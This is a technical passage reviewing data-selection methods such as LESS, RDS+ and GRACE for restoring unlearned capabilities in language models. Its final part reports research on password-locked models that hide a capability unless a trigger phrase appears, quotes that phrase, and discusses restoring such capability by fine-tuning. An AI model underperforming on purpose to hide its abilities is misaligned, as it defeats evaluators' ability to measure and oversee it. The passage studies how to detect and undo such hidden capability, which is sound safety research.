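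In practice, the correction matters less than this example suggests. Xia and colleagues compared the scoring rules after a warm-up on the whole pool. Models trained on data selected with Adam steps averaged 50.5 on the three benchmarks, compared with 49.7 for plain gradients and 46.0 for random selection. Plain gradients did slightly better than Adam steps on one benchmark. A simpler approximation of Adam, which keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, averaged 47.8.

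### Why LESS trains before it scores

TracIn scores data using checkpoints that themselves depend on the data we choose. The warm-up avoids this circularity and also supplies Adam's averages $m$ and $v$, which depend on every earlier gradient in the run. *Query-based Submodular Data Selection for Efficient Instruction Tuning* (2026) still uses a random warm-up to avoid the same circularity.

When Xia and colleagues skipped the warm-up and took gradients from the pretrained Llama-2-7B, models trained on the selected data averaged 46.2, hardly better than random selection. Gradients from Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Meta had already instruction-tuned on other data, did no better. The average was 49.3 with the 5% warm-up, 49.9 with a warm-up on 25% of the pool, and 50.5 with a warm-up on the whole pool.

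The warm-up itself may account for only part of the 3.1-point difference, because skipping it also removes the Adam averages and leaves only one set of weights. Using a single checkpoint from the warm-up lowered the average from 49.3 to 47.8, and using plain gradients reduced the score by 0.8 points in the test above. If those effects add up, they explain about 2.3 of the 3.1 points.

Xia and colleagues suspect that gradients change a lot at the start of instruction tuning and then settle. Later measurements support the idea that they settle. In *Refreshing Less, Selecting Better*, Su, Zhang and Zhang (2026) warmed up two newer models, saved the candidates' gradients at step 80, and combined them with fresh target gradients from step 120. The resulting rankings had correlations of 0.952 to 0.991 with rankings that used only fresh gradients. But the top tenth of the rankings with old gradients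 missed 10% to 22% of the examples in the fresh top tenth, so the training set can differ noticeably even when the rankings of the whole pool are similar.

When LESS is used for restoration, a smaller pool probably needs a larger warm-up share or smaller batches. Xia and colleagues trained in batches of 128, so their 13,500 warm-up examples gave about 106 steps per epoch. With a pool of 10,000, a 5% warm-up has only 500 examples, or about four steps per epoch, so Adam's moving averages would be based on very little data.

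A warm-up on random candidates may itself restore part of the removed capability, and the scores would then be based on a partly restored model. The final test is still valid as long as the final training restarts from the unlearned weights. If it continued from the warmed-up weights, the tester would have to count the warm-up examples towards the budget.

### Why the score uses a cosine

The loss on a training example is the average of the losses on the tokens of its answer, so its gradient is an average of token gradients. These point in partly different directions, so they partly cancel, and they cancel more in longer answers, which makes the example's gradient shorter. If each token gradient were a shared direction plus independent noise, the noise in the average would shrink with the square root of the answer's length, so going from 4 tokens to 100 would cut it to a fifth. Xia and colleagues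 consider a model like this but doubt that the noise is independent, since the tokens of a text are related. The measured gradients do get shorter as answers get longer, and so do Adam's steps.

Short answers tend to have larger gradients, which increase the inner product, so selecting by inner product favours them. The table below shows the effect on the selected data, with the average answer length in tokens in brackets. MMLU has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. In TydiQA, the model has to search a passage for the answer to a question, in one of nine languages. BBH is a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

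| Target | Random | Chosen by inner product | Chosen by cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 46.5 (105) | 47.3 (11) | 50.2 (15) |
| TydiQA | 52.7 (105) | 52.3 (20) | 56.2 (44) |
| BBH | 38.9 (105) | 37.4 (19) | 41.5 (101) |

Choosing by inner product did worse than choosing at random on two of the three targets. Choosing by cosine selected short answers for MMLU, where the right answer is a single letter, and answers of about the pool's average length for BBH, where the target examples reason step by step, so it doesn't simply favour long answers.

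Dividing by the length of the gradient reverses the order of our three candidates almost completely:

| Candidate | Gradient | Inner product with (1, 2) | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 4 | 0.80 |
| B | (10, −4) | 2 | 0.08 |
| C | (0.3, 0.6) | 1.5 | 1.00 |

Ranking by cosine moves C from last place to first. B drops to last, which seems right because most of its long step goes in a direction that doesn't lower the target loss. But the cosine also ignores how much the model can learn from an example. By the one-step estimate, it would take nearly three SGD steps on C to lower the target loss as much as one step on A.

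When the model already predicts an answer almost perfectly, the example's gradient is close to zero, but its direction can still match the target's. For instance, a damaged model might still solve some of the sums in a candidate pool. Those sums could get a high cosine similarity yet add almost nothing to the training. Adam doesn't correct for this in the final run, because it rescales the average gradient of a whole batch, which a very small gradient barely affects.

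Xia and colleagues see normalization as a workaround for the length problem. They think the solution is to choose individual tokens to train on, since only some tokens in an answer help the target, but computing a separate gradient for every token takes too much compute.

### One ranking for many subtasks

LESS used 285 target examples for MMLU (five per subject), nine for TydiQA (one per language) and 69 for BBH (three for each of 23 tasks). It averages the gradients within each subtask but not across subtasks, because an average over all of MMLU would mix what helps with law and what helps with algebra.

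Ranking candidates by their maximum score across subtasks lets LESS select an example that helps with only one subtask, but it ignores any harm the example does to the others. Suppose one candidate scores 0.6 on arithmetic and −0.3 on dates, and another scores 0.5 on both. LESS ranks the first higher, though someone repairing a model that has lost both skills would want the second. Using the maximum also doesn't guarantee each subtask a share of the training set. If the pool aligns more closely with Bengali than with Korean, nearly all the selected examples can be ones that scored highest on Bengali.

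Because LESS, like TracIn, scores each candidate separately, its top-ranked examples can be much less varied than the pool. Su and colleagues mixed 5,000 school mathematics problems from GSM8K with 5,000 general instructions and used gradient scores to pick 1,000 examples for GSM8K. All 1,000 came from the mathematics problems, but the trained model scored 13 points lower on GSM8K than one trained on a random selection. Su and colleagues attribute this to the narrow range of sources and lengths. When they set quotas for both, selection with gradient scores did 12 points better than random selection.

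### Results on the models of 2024

Xia and colleagues built their pool from four public instruction datasets and tested three models released in 2023. They used LoRA for the final training too, again for four epochs, and averaged the results over three random seeds. The scores are accuracy for MMLU, F1 (word overlap with the correct answer) for TydiQA and exact match for BBH, all out of 100. The fifth column shows the scores when Llama-2-7B chose the data for the other two models.

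| Model and target | No fine-tuning | Random 5% | LESS 5% | LESS 5%, chosen by Llama-2-7B | Full pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, MMLU | 45.6 | 46.5 | 50.2 | – | 51.6 |
| Llama-2-7B, TydiQA | 46.4 | 52.7 | 56.2 | – | 54.0 |
| Llama-2-7B, BBH | 38.3 | 38.9 | 41.5 | – | 43.2 |
| Llama-2-13B, MMLU | 55.3 | 53.4 | 54.0 | 54.6 | 54.5 |
| Llama-2-13B, TydiQA | 53.1 | 53.0 | 54.6 | 57.5 | 54.3 |
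| Llama-2-13B, BBH | 46.2 | 47.0 | 50.6 | 49.9 | 50.8 |
| Mistral-7B, MMLU | 62.4 | 60.0 | 61.8 | 60.6 | 60.4 |
| Mistral-7B, TydiQA | 49.6 | 56.9 | 60.3 | 61.7 | 57.7 |
| Mistral-7B, BBH | 54.9 | 54.5 | 56.0 | 56.0 | 53.0 |

When LESS used each model's own gradients to select its training data, it beat random selection in all nine cases. Xia and colleagues describe the gains as 2 to 5 points, but their figures range from 0.6 to 3.7, with an average of 2.5. Training on the selected 5% beat training on the full pool in five of the nine cases, including all three on TydiQA. Xia and colleagues attribute this to data in the full pool that is irrelevant or harmful for a given task.

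Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B both scored higher on MMLU with no fine-tuning than after fine-tuning on the data LESS chose for them. This weakens the MMLU results as evidence for LESS, because in those two cases good selection only limited the damage from fine-tuning.

Having more relevant data can also help more than selecting it better. On GSM8K, a model trained on a random 5% of the pool scored 17.0%, one trained on the 5% chosen by LESS scored 21.0%, and one trained on the full pool scored 30.5%. The pool contained many problems like those in GSM8K, so cutting it to 5% removed most of them.

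An alternative to LESS is to train on the target examples directly, which Xia and colleagues tried for 100 steps. LESS did better in eight of the nine cases, and direct training lowered the TydiQA scores of two of the three models. On the third, Llama-2-7B, training on the nine TydiQA examples raised the score from 46.4 to 52.8, about as much as training on 13,500 random examples did. That is a strong result for anyone with a small budget, so a restoration experiment should include direct training as a baseline.

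The evaluation prompts also contained the target examples as demonstrations, so the gains in the table measure how much training helped a model that already had those examples in its prompt.

LESS also beat three ways of choosing data for Llama-2-7B that need less computation. The best of these was BM25, a standard search-engine formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a query, and LESS beat it by 1.7 to 3.5 points. An example from TydiQA suggests why. Given a target question in Bengali about a Bengali passage, BM25 and a method based on the model's internal representations both chose Bengali texts for unrelated tasks (filling in a missing word and classifying hate speech), while LESS chose an English question about an English passage. *Using LESS Data to Tune Models*, an April 2024 blog post about the method, reports the same pattern in the top examples for other questions.

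A few hand-picked examples are only weak evidence about what gradients capture in general. Xia and colleagues also looked at candidates with negative scores and found no obvious pattern to explain why they would harm the target. LESS is also limited because it selects for lower loss on the target examples, and lower loss did not always bring higher accuracy in their training runs. Later comparisons, including *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026), retested LESS on newer models.

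### Choosing data with a different model

In the table, data selected with Llama-2-7B's gradients worked about as well for the other models as data selected with their own gradients. It scored higher in three of six cases, lower in two and the same in one. If a model's own gradients were much more informative than another model's, the data selected with them should have scored higher more often. The derivation behind LESS implies that a selection should carry over when the inner products between examples' gradients are roughly equal in the two models.

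Selection across models worked less well with Pythia, a family of models from 14 million to 12 billion weights. For the 12-billion model on TydiQA, training on random data scored 14.9. Data chosen with the 14-million model scored 17.7, with the 410-million model 19.4 and with the 1-billion model 32.6, close to the 33.2 from the full pool. Xia and colleagues conclude that even the smallest model can choose data for larger ones, though it can't do the task itself. This conclusion seems too strong, because each setting was run only once and the smallest model's choices were no better than random for the 6.9-billion model. When Pythia models were used to choose data for Llama-2-7B, the scores were 48.7, 53.0 and 51.7, compared with 52.7 for random data.

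In restoration, the unlearned model and its original share an architecture and have very similar weights, so we might expect data selected with either model's gradients to work well for training the other. But unlearning changes the model's behaviour on exactly the material we want to restore, so the two models' gradients are most likely to differ on that material. None of these transfer tests covers this case.

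### Computing cost

Computing the gradients for the whole pool took Xia and colleagues 48 hours on a single A100 GPU, and the stored vectors took up 17.7 gigabytes. Shorter vectors save space but slightly lower the average score, which was 48.4 with 1,024 numbers per vector and 49.7 with 8,192. These tests used a warm-up on the whole pool and one run per setting.

Once the vectors exist, scoring the pool for a new task takes less than a minute, plus the time to compute gradients for a few target examples. The method therefore uses much less compute per task when someone has many tasks. The advantage is less clear for a single task, because LESS makes a forward and a backward pass over the whole pool at each of four checkpoints, the same number of passes as four epochs of training on the full pool. *Using LESS Data to Tune Models* nevertheless describes selection and training together as faster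 than training on everything.

A new model also needs a new set of gradients. *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (2026), which proposes a rival method, reports about 320 hours on four H100 processors for this stage, and about 460 hours for the 9-billion-weight Qwen3.5. These times depend heavily on the size of the pool and the length of its texts. Using one model's gradients to select data for another avoids repeating this stage, if the selected data also works for the second model.

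Zhang, Wong and colleagues (2026) estimate in *LESSER* that LESS would take 56.2 hours on one A100 for a pool of 197,196 examples, extrapolating from a timed run on 10,000. They also estimate that computing the gradients takes at least 97% of the combined computation for gradients and final training. Their faster version uses only the gradient of the model's last layer, which is the error in the predicted token probabilities multiplied by the activations entering that layer, summed over the answer's tokens. A forward pass provides both the error and the activations. This version needs no warm-up and reduces the time to 3.2 hours, and its final scores differ from those of LESS by 1.3 points on average.

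Su and colleagues rank the candidates using old gradients, then recompute gradients for only the top 30%. This selected the same top 10% of candidates as full recomputation in every setting they tried and made the gradient stage about 3.5 times as fast.

Even the original method is fast enough for a restoration pool. Zhang and colleagues needed 2,563 seconds to process 10,000 candidates at one checkpoint of a 7-billion-parameter model, so four checkpoints would take just under three hours.

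## Does gradient-based selection beat random and cheaper choices?

LESS beat random selection in its developers' own tests, but those tests don't show which part of the method was responsible. Every selection method combines a representation, which turns each example into a vector, with a selection rule, which fills the training set using the distances between candidates and target examples. Earlier papers changed both at once, along with the pool and the budget. In *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues vary one choice at a time.

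The main candidate pool is Tulu V2, with about 198,000 instructions and answers. The target tasks are TydiQA, BBH, GSM8K, MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and Codex (a set of Python programming problems). Each task has between 8 and 81 target examples.

### Cheaper representations

RDS+ represents an example by the model's own internal activations. Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, run the text through the model once and average the last layer's activations over its $L$ tokens, giving more weight to later tokens:

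$$\text{vector} = \sum_{i=1}^{L} w_i h_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{i}{1 + 2 + \dots + L}$$

For a text of four tokens, the weights are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Later tokens get more weight because the model processes text from left to right, so only the later activations can reflect most of the text.

Sentence embeddings come from a separate, much smaller network trained to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. Nayak and colleagues use one called GTR-T5 Base. Neither representation involves a loss, so neither measures directly how training on an example would change the model.

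Both need far less computation than gradients. A forward pass takes roughly two operations per weight per token, and a forward and backward pass together take roughly six. LESS runs both passes at four checkpoints, for a total of 24 operations, while RDS+ runs a single forward pass, which takes two. This twelvefold difference matters for a pool of 200,000 examples but much less for a restoration pool, which even LESS can process in a few hours.

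Another way to save computation is to take the gradients from a small model. Nayak and colleagues used SmolLM-135M to choose data for Llama-2-7B. Its selections matched or beat random ones on all five tasks and sometimes beat those made with Llama-2-7B's own gradients. Pythia-160M is about the same size, but its selections did no better than random ones on several tasks. It isn't clear how to tell in advance which small model will work.

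### Does closeness to the targets predict performance?

If a representation captures how useful examples are, training on candidates close to the targets should help more than training on distant ones. To test this, Nayak and colleagues ranked the pool by closeness to the targets under each representation and split it into ten equal parts. They trained Llama-2-7B on the closest 500 examples from each part.

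With LESS gradients, the loss on the target examples rose fairly steadily from the nearest part to the farthest on all five tasks. RDS+ and the embeddings showed little or no such pattern. On BBH, the part that RDS+ placed farthest from the targets produced the lowest loss. Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test with their cheaper last-layer gradients and found an average rank correlation of 0.86 between distance and loss, close to LESS's and far above RDS+'s.

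Accuracy followed LESS distance on four of the five tasks, but a lower loss didn't reliably mean a higher score. When Nayak and colleagues compared only the nearest parts of the data, selecting data by embeddings gave better task performance than LESS on four of the five tasks, despite a much higher loss on the target examples.

One likely reason is that the loss was measured on the same few target examples used to choose the data. For GSM8K, there were eight of these examples and 1,319 test questions. A model can get better at predicting eight worked solutions without getting better at solving other problems. The loss also covers every token of a reference answer, including its wording and layout, while GSM8K accuracy depends only on the final number.

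The ordering was also less useful among examples that were already close. Nayak and colleagues took the nearest tenth of the pool, nearly 20,000 examples, and divided it into ten again. Loss still correlated with LESS distance, but accuracy was similar across the smaller groups. This suggests that when choosing 100 examples, avoiding irrelevant data matters more than finding the exact top 100.

Zhang and colleagues provide further evidence for this. When they used their method and LESS to choose 5,000 examples each for Llama-2-7B, the two sets shared only about 7% of their examples, though the two methods' final scores are close. Batches of the selected examples pushed the weights in similar directions, which may explain how such different sets could work about equally well.

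### What happens as the budget grows?

Nayak and colleagues next fixed the selection rule and varied the budget from 500 to 10,000 examples, with three training runs per setting. LESS gave the lowest loss on the target examples for all five tasks. RDS+ and the embeddings sometimes did worse than random selection on this measure.

The table shows the task scores that Zhang and colleagues report for Llama-2-7B at two of the budgets. They retrained and retested the models for MMLU-Pro because many models in the original test had not answered in the expected format.

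| Task | LESS, 1,000 | RDS+, 1,000 | Random, 1,000 | LESS, 10,000 | RDS+, 10,000 | Random, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TydiQA | 54.6 | 46.2 | 49.4 | 53.6 | 50.7 | 52.1 |
| MMLU-Pro | 19.2 | 19.6 | 16.3 | 21.0 | 20.7 | 20.7 |
| GSM8K | 19.2 | 22.2 | 15.0 | 22.6 | 24.2 | 17.3 |
| Codex | 25.0 | 27.7 | 26.4 | 26.6 | 29.7 | 30.6 |
| BBH | 40.5 | 40.3 | 39.1 | 43.1 | 42.7 | 41.5 |

On average, LESS beat random selection by 2.5 points with 1,000 examples and by 0.9 with 10,000. RDS+, which needs less compute, beat random selection by 2.0 and 1.2 points, so it did nearly as well as LESS with 1,000 examples and slightly better with 10,000.

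These averages combine tasks with very different results. Across the four models and three budgets that Zhang and colleagues list, LESS beat random selection on TydiQA in all 12 comparisons, while RDS+ did worse than random selection in 10. On GSM8K, LESS beat RDS+ in all three comparisons on Qwen3-4B-Base, but RDS+ beat LESS in eight of the nine on the other models. On the programming problems, LESS did worse than random selection in nine of 12 comparisons. Most of those gaps are small, and the test has only 148 problems, but there is no evidence here that gradients help to choose coding data from this pool.

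The random baseline is noisy too. When Zhang and colleagues drew new random subsets for one model, its scores changed by up to 3.0 points. OLMo3-7B scored 61.5 on GSM8K when trained on 1,000 randomly selected examples, 28.7 with 5,000 and 70.0 with 10,000. An advantage of a point or two on a single task is therefore weak evidence that a method works.

Embeddings also come fairly close to LESS in other pools. *Beyond Similarity* (Zhao, Du and colleagues, 2025) compared LESS with the Sentence-BERT embedding on three models, three pools and five tasks, at budgets of 1% and 5% of the pool. LESS did better in 56 of the 90 comparisons, with an average advantage of 1.1 points. The study had no random baseline, so it doesn't show whether either method beats random selection.

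RDS+ may not be the best way to use internal activations either. *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) reports that less redundant versions of these vectors beat RDS+ by 0.7 to 1.5 points. But those results are for selections of 70,000 and 100,000 examples, far larger than any restoration set.

### Why random selection catches up

Part of the explanation is that good selection helps most at the start of training. Zhang and colleagues tracked the loss on the target examples over runs of 80 updates. After ten updates, models trained on data selected by LESS had typically achieved 82% of their largest fall in loss, compared with 35% for models trained on random data. Those ten updates used 1,280 examples, so a restoration run on 100 examples would fall well within the period when selection made the most difference.

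Nayak and colleagues also derive an upper limit on how much a selected set can gain over a random one. The limit uses the Wasserstein distance $W$, the smallest average distance that points must move to turn one collection into another. With probability at least $1 - 2\delta$, the difference in test loss between training on $B$ random examples and training on the $B$ examples closest to the targets is at most

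$$C\left(C_d\,\Delta\,B^{-1/d} + \Delta\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2B}} + W(\text{pool}, \text{targets}) + W(\text{closest set}, \text{targets})\right)$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the vectors, $\Delta$ is the greatest distance between two candidates, $C_d$ depends only on $d$, and $C$ depends on how smoothly the loss changes with the weights and the data. The first two terms shrink as the budget grows.

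This fits the experiments only loosely. LESS vectors have 8,192 dimensions, and at that size $B^{-1/d}$ falls by only 0.04% between budgets of 500 and 10,000. If the vectors varied in only ten dimensions, which is possible, it would fall by 26%. The distance between the pool and the targets doesn't shrink as the budget grows. The proof also assumes a strongly convex training loss, which neural networks don't have. The formula is therefore consistent with a shrinking gap but doesn't predict how fast it shrinks.

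The gap should also close for a simpler reason. With a larger budget, selection uses up the most relevant candidates and has to include less relevant ones. If the budget covered the whole pool, every method would select the same data.

### Newer models and the Dolci pool

Nayak and colleagues repeated the experiments with Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B-Base and OLMo3-7B. LESS distance still predicted loss in all four models, and LESS still did best on most tasks. But on SmolLM3 and Qwen3, which had much longer pretraining, accuracy on BBH and Codex followed distance less closely.

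The gains also depended heavily on the model. With 1,000 examples, LESS beat random selection by an average of 4.6 points on Llama-3.2-3B but only 0.8 on Qwen3-4B-Base. On MMLU-Pro, the Qwen3 model did better without fine-tuning than after fine-tuning on any of the selected sets. Nayak and colleagues suggest that the model may have had little left to learn from the pool, or that test questions may have leaked into its pretraining data. Nobody had deliberately removed a capability from any of these models, which would have left more room for improvement.

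Changing the pool made more of a difference. Nayak and colleagues drew 200,000 examples from Dolci Instruct, a newer collection with more mathematics, code and multilingual data. LESS distance again predicted loss, but RDS+ and the embeddings often matched or beat LESS on BBH, Codex and GSM8K. LESS kept its advantage only on TydiQA. Random selection was competitive at larger budgets, which they attribute to the quality of the pool, since careful curation leaves fewer bad examples for a selection method to avoid.

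### How the selection rule changes the training set

With LESS vectors held fixed, Nayak and colleagues compared several ways of turning distances into a training set:

- **Top scores** gives each candidate its highest similarity to any target example and takes the highest-scoring candidates. LESS uses nearly the same rule but first averages the target gradients within each subtask.
- **Round-robin** goes through the target examples in turn. Each one gets the most similar candidate still left in the pool, and the rounds continue until the budget is full.
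- **Unbalanced optimal transport** gives each target an equal amount of mass and finds the cheapest way to send it to the candidates, where sending it farther costs more. It keeps the candidates that receive the most. Irrelevant candidates can receive nothing.
- **KNN-KDE** spreads each target's mass over its nearest neighbours but gives less to neighbours in crowded regions, so a group of near-copies doesn't receive the full amount many times over.

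Round-robin generally worked best at small budgets on Tulu V2, while optimal transport and KNN-KDE did better at large ones. Selecting the top scores usually did worst, probably because it doesn't guarantee each target example a share of the budget, as round-robin does. On Dolci, no rule was consistently best.

A model with two weights shows the problem. Suppose one target example is an addition with gradient (1, 0), another is a subtraction with gradient (0, 1), and we can choose two of these three candidates:

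| Candidate | Gradient | Cosine with addition | Cosine with subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| D: 48 + 27 | (1, 0.5) | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| E: 48 + 37 | (1, 0.45) | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| F: 52 − 17 | (0.6, 1) | 0.51 | 0.86 |

Selecting by top score picks E and D, which are almost the same sum. Round-robin picks E for addition and F for subtraction, but it doesn't always prevent near-duplicates. If addition were the only target, it would also pick E and then D.

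Matching the summed gradient deals with the duplicates directly. *GRACE* (Bushipaka, D'Angelo et al., 2026) does this with non-negative orthogonal matching pursuit. The procedure selects the candidate whose gradient best matches the target gradient, weights that gradient to fit the target as closely as possible, and subtracts it from the target. The remainder is the part of the target gradient that the selected examples don't yet account for. The procedure then selects the candidate that best matches this remainder and recalculates all the weights, none of which can be negative.

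For our example, the summed target gradient is (1, 1). F matches it best, with a cosine of 0.97 and a weight of 1.18. Subtracting 1.18 times (0.6, 1) leaves (0.29, −0.18). E matches this remainder slightly better than D, so the procedure selects E. Reweighting F to 0.75 and E to 0.55 makes their weighted gradients sum exactly to the target, so adding D can't improve the match. If addition were the only target, the procedure would select E and then reject D, because D's gradient points slightly away from the remainder.

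Bushipaka and colleagues built GRACE to find data for unlearning, not for restoring a capability. In one test, they hid 100 passages related to Harry Potter among about 15,000 ordinary instructions and used ten of the passages to search for the other 90. On Llama-3.1-8B, GRACE found 47% of those 90. RASLIK, which ranks candidates by the cosine of the same compressed gradients, found 29%, and sentence embeddings found 48%. When they hid biosecurity questions among medical instructions, GRACE found 82%, RASLIK 62% and the embeddings 56%. Looking beyond individual cosines helped in both tests, but using gradients instead of embeddings helped only in the second. Neither test measured how well a model learns from the selected examples.

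Zhao and colleagues test a method that also considers how the selected examples relate to each other. It rejects any candidate whose gradient points away from that of an example already in the set, then picks the remaining candidate most similar to the example it has just added. The resulting data beat the LESS selection in 89 of 90 comparisons and tied in the other, with an average gain of 2.6 points. Because the method favors similar examples, avoiding duplicates probably doesn't explain the gain. The method also represents the targets differently from LESS, so the comparison doesn't show which change helped.

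The one-step estimate scores each example separately, so it does not penalize duplicates. But a few target examples cover only part of a skill, and training on ten versions of the same arithmetic problem is unlikely to help with the rest.

### Are influential examples worse than random ones?

Schoenegger and Roth (2026) report in *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* that common ways of selecting influential examples often do worse than random selection. They tested how well a weighted average of the selected examples' gradients, with no negative weights, could reproduce the gradient of the model's output. They didn't measure task accuracy, because they wanted to explain the output by showing a person a few relevant training examples.

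Their score compares the squared length of the output's gradient with the squared error of the reconstruction, on a logarithmic scale. Zero decibels means that the reconstruction is no better than a vector of zeros, and higher is better. With ten examples per output, on models of up to about a billion weights, the results were:

| Selection | Score in decibels |
|---|---|
| Most influential, by either of two gradient methods | about −22 to −23 |
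| Random | −2.6 |
| Least influential, by either gradient method | −0.1 |
| Most words in common (BM25) | 22.2 |

LESS was one of the two gradient methods. A score of −22 decibels means that the squared error is about 160 times the squared length of the gradient being reconstructed. In one case that Schoenegger and Roth examined closely, several of the most influential examples had nearly identical prompts. Choosing examples that covered more of the 100 most influential candidates improved the scores by a few decibels, but they remained far below the scores for random selection.

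The scoring rule may explain much of this result. The weights must add up to one, so they can't shrink the contribution of a set of examples that all have long gradients. The least influential examples also beat random selection, although they scored slightly below a vector of zeros.

Schoenegger and Roth tested the score by training for one step on each selected set and measuring how much more likely this made the original output than a step on random examples did. Across all selections, the score's correlation with this gain was only 0.09. The correlation was 0.58 among selections that scored above zero, but the average scores of the gradient-based selections were all below zero. The finding is therefore a good reason to check a small training set for near-copies, but weak evidence that a model learns less from gradient selection than from random selection.

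## How few examples bring back a capability that was only hidden?

The comparisons of selection methods above mostly used 500 or more training examples, but a hidden capability can come back with far fewer. Greenblatt and colleagues measured how many it takes in password-locked models, which imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contains a password. An earlier Redwood Research post, *Password-locked models*, gives two reasons to study such models. Researchers can use them to test how well evaluations work on a model that performs below its ability, and how well an organisation could hide what its models can do.

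### Building a password-locked model

Locking a model takes a strong source of answers and a weak one. For each problem $x$, the researchers collect an answer from each source and fine-tune the model on both:

$$D_{\text{lock}} = \{(x,\; y_{\text{weak}})\}\;\cup\;\{(\text{password} + x + \text{password},\; y_{\text{strong}})\}$$

The usual password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!". Most of the prompts paired with weak answers contained a wrong password, so the model had to learn to recognise the right one.

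The score with the password is a known ceiling for any attempt at restoration, and the score without it is the floor. Both scores come from the same weights, so a method that stops short of the ceiling has failed to restore some capability that the weights still support. With an unlearned model, a shortfall could also mean that part of the capability is gone.

Greenblatt and colleagues locked models on four main tasks and kept separate problems for locking, restoring and testing.

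| Task | Problems | Locked model | Weak model it imitates | Good demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing programs | 3,837 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | GPT-4 solutions |
| MATH (mathematics with written reasoning) | 12,500 | Deepseek-7B-Math | Pythia-1B | GPT-4 solutions |
| Code critiques | 3,726 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | GPT-4 critiques |
| MMLU | 15,439 | Mistral-7B | Pythia-7B | Correct letters |

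For the critiques, GPT-4 put a mistake into a working program and explained it, and the locked model had to find the mistake. A critique counted as correct if its sentence embedding was close enough to the embedding of GPT-4's explanation. This measure is weaker than running a program against test cases, because a critique can score higher just by sounding like GPT-4's explanation.

### One demonstration or several hundred

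On the three tasks with long answers, training on four demonstrations worked almost as well as training on 512, and a single demonstration often restored most of the lost performance. The programming and MATH scores came close to the ceiling. In one MATH experiment, for example, the locked model solved 3% of the problems without the password and about 45% after training on 512 demonstrations.

Worked examples in the prompt didn't help. Greenblatt and colleagues also tried guessed passwords and simple jailbreaks, but only prompts containing text very close to the real password raised the score.

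The model trained on the single demonstration hundreds of times, whereas gradient similarity describes the effect of only one small step. The researchers also used test scores to choose the number of passes, which makes the results slightly optimistic.

MMLU, where each answer is a single letter, needed a few hundred examples. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a long answer carries more information than a letter and is harder to memorise. We can illustrate the difference in information by treating restoration as a choice between two behaviours the model already has. Suppose the correct letter has a probability of 0.60 under the strong behaviour and 0.35 under the weak one. Each correct letter then favours the strong behaviour by a factor of 1.7, and four letters favour it by a factor of about 9. If the strong behaviour makes each token of a 200-token program 10% more probable, the whole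 program favours it by a factor of $1.1^{200}$, or about 190 million.

By this estimate, about 35 answer letters would be worth one program, but the MMLU experiment needed a few hundred. Memorisation may account for some of the difference. Four letters with four options each hold only eight bits, so a model can fit them without changing how it answers anything else. The MMLU experiment also used a different base model and locking method, so answer length may not be the whole explanation.

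### Poor demonstrations set a lower limit

When the locked models trained on demonstrations from Llama-7B, which often gets these tasks wrong, they ended up better than Llama-7B but often far below their ceiling, no matter how many demonstrations they trained on. They probably did better than Llama-7B because they couldn't reproduce all of its errors. Greenblatt and colleagues argue that this result weakens the conclusions of evaluations like Anthropic's for Claude 3 in 2024, which used demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude.

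Correct demonstrations can also fail to restore a capability fully if they are hard for the model to imitate. On the critique task, training on a few reference critiques raised the score quickly, but it then levelled off well below the ceiling. Training on critiques from the strong model itself raised it very close to the ceiling. A tester who had only the reference critiques might have concluded that part of the skill was gone.

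As a control, Greenblatt and colleagues trained the locked models on the weak model's own answers. This should have taught them nothing new, but scores still rose slightly on two of the four tasks. Further training apparently weakens the lock whatever the data. The gains were much smaller than those from good demonstrations, and were largest when training ran four times as long. Anyone testing a selection method should therefore include a run on poor answers and credit the selected examples only with the improvement over that run.

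### Restoring one subject by training on another

The demonstrations did not have to cover the whole capability. Greenblatt and colleagues trained the model on 512 demonstrations from one part of a task and tested it on the other parts. Training on algebra alone restored performance on the rest of MATH about as well as training on all of MATH, and so did training on a single difficulty level. In a model locked on both programming and MATH, demonstrations of either skill restored both. Transfer between MMLU subjects was usually good but depended more on the subject.

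Transfer stayed roughly as strong when the researchers gave each subject its own password and trained the model to answer badly when it saw the wrong one. They tested this because all the subjects had originally shared a password, so the model might have needed to unlearn only one password requirement.

But some of these separate locks worked poorly. When each difficulty level had its own password, the model still scored 31% on MATH without one, compared with 4% when it was locked with a single password, so there was much less to restore. The locks by MATH category and by skill worked better, with scores of 3% and 5% without a password, so they provide better evidence. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that answering correctly in general may be more salient to the model than answering correctly in biology, for example.

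The locks also generalized across subjects. When the researchers left a subject out of the locking data, the model still underperformed on it, and demonstrations from that subject were no more effective than demonstrations from other subjects.

Data selection can therefore help little on long-answer tasks, at least in these models. If nearly any correct solution restores the skill, finding the best one gains almost nothing. Selection could matter more on a task like MMLU, where restoration took hundreds of examples.

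### Restoration with grades alone

Sometimes nobody can write a good demonstration but it is still possible to check an answer, for instance by running a program. Reinforcement learning uses such checks to reward the model's own successful attempts. Greenblatt and colleagues tried two main versions without using the password:

- **Expert iteration** has the model attempt 640 problems, keeps the 64 best answers, fine-tunes on them and starts again with the updated model. Fifty rounds require 32,000 graded answers.
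- **Iterated DPO** (direct preference optimization) has the model answer each of 1,100 problems twice and trains it to prefer the better answer when the grades differ. Twelve rounds require 26,400 graded answers.

Both methods recovered most of the lost performance on programming and critiques, provided the weak behaviour was good enough to begin with. They did worse on MATH when the locked model imitated Pythia-1B, which almost never solves these problems. At a success rate of 3%, 640 attempts yield about 19 correct answers, so expert iteration would have to fill the other 45 of the 64 places in its training set with wrong ones. It needs a success rate of 10% to fill them all with correct answers. Learning failed when the locked model imitated a source of random tokens, because there was almost nothing correct to reward.

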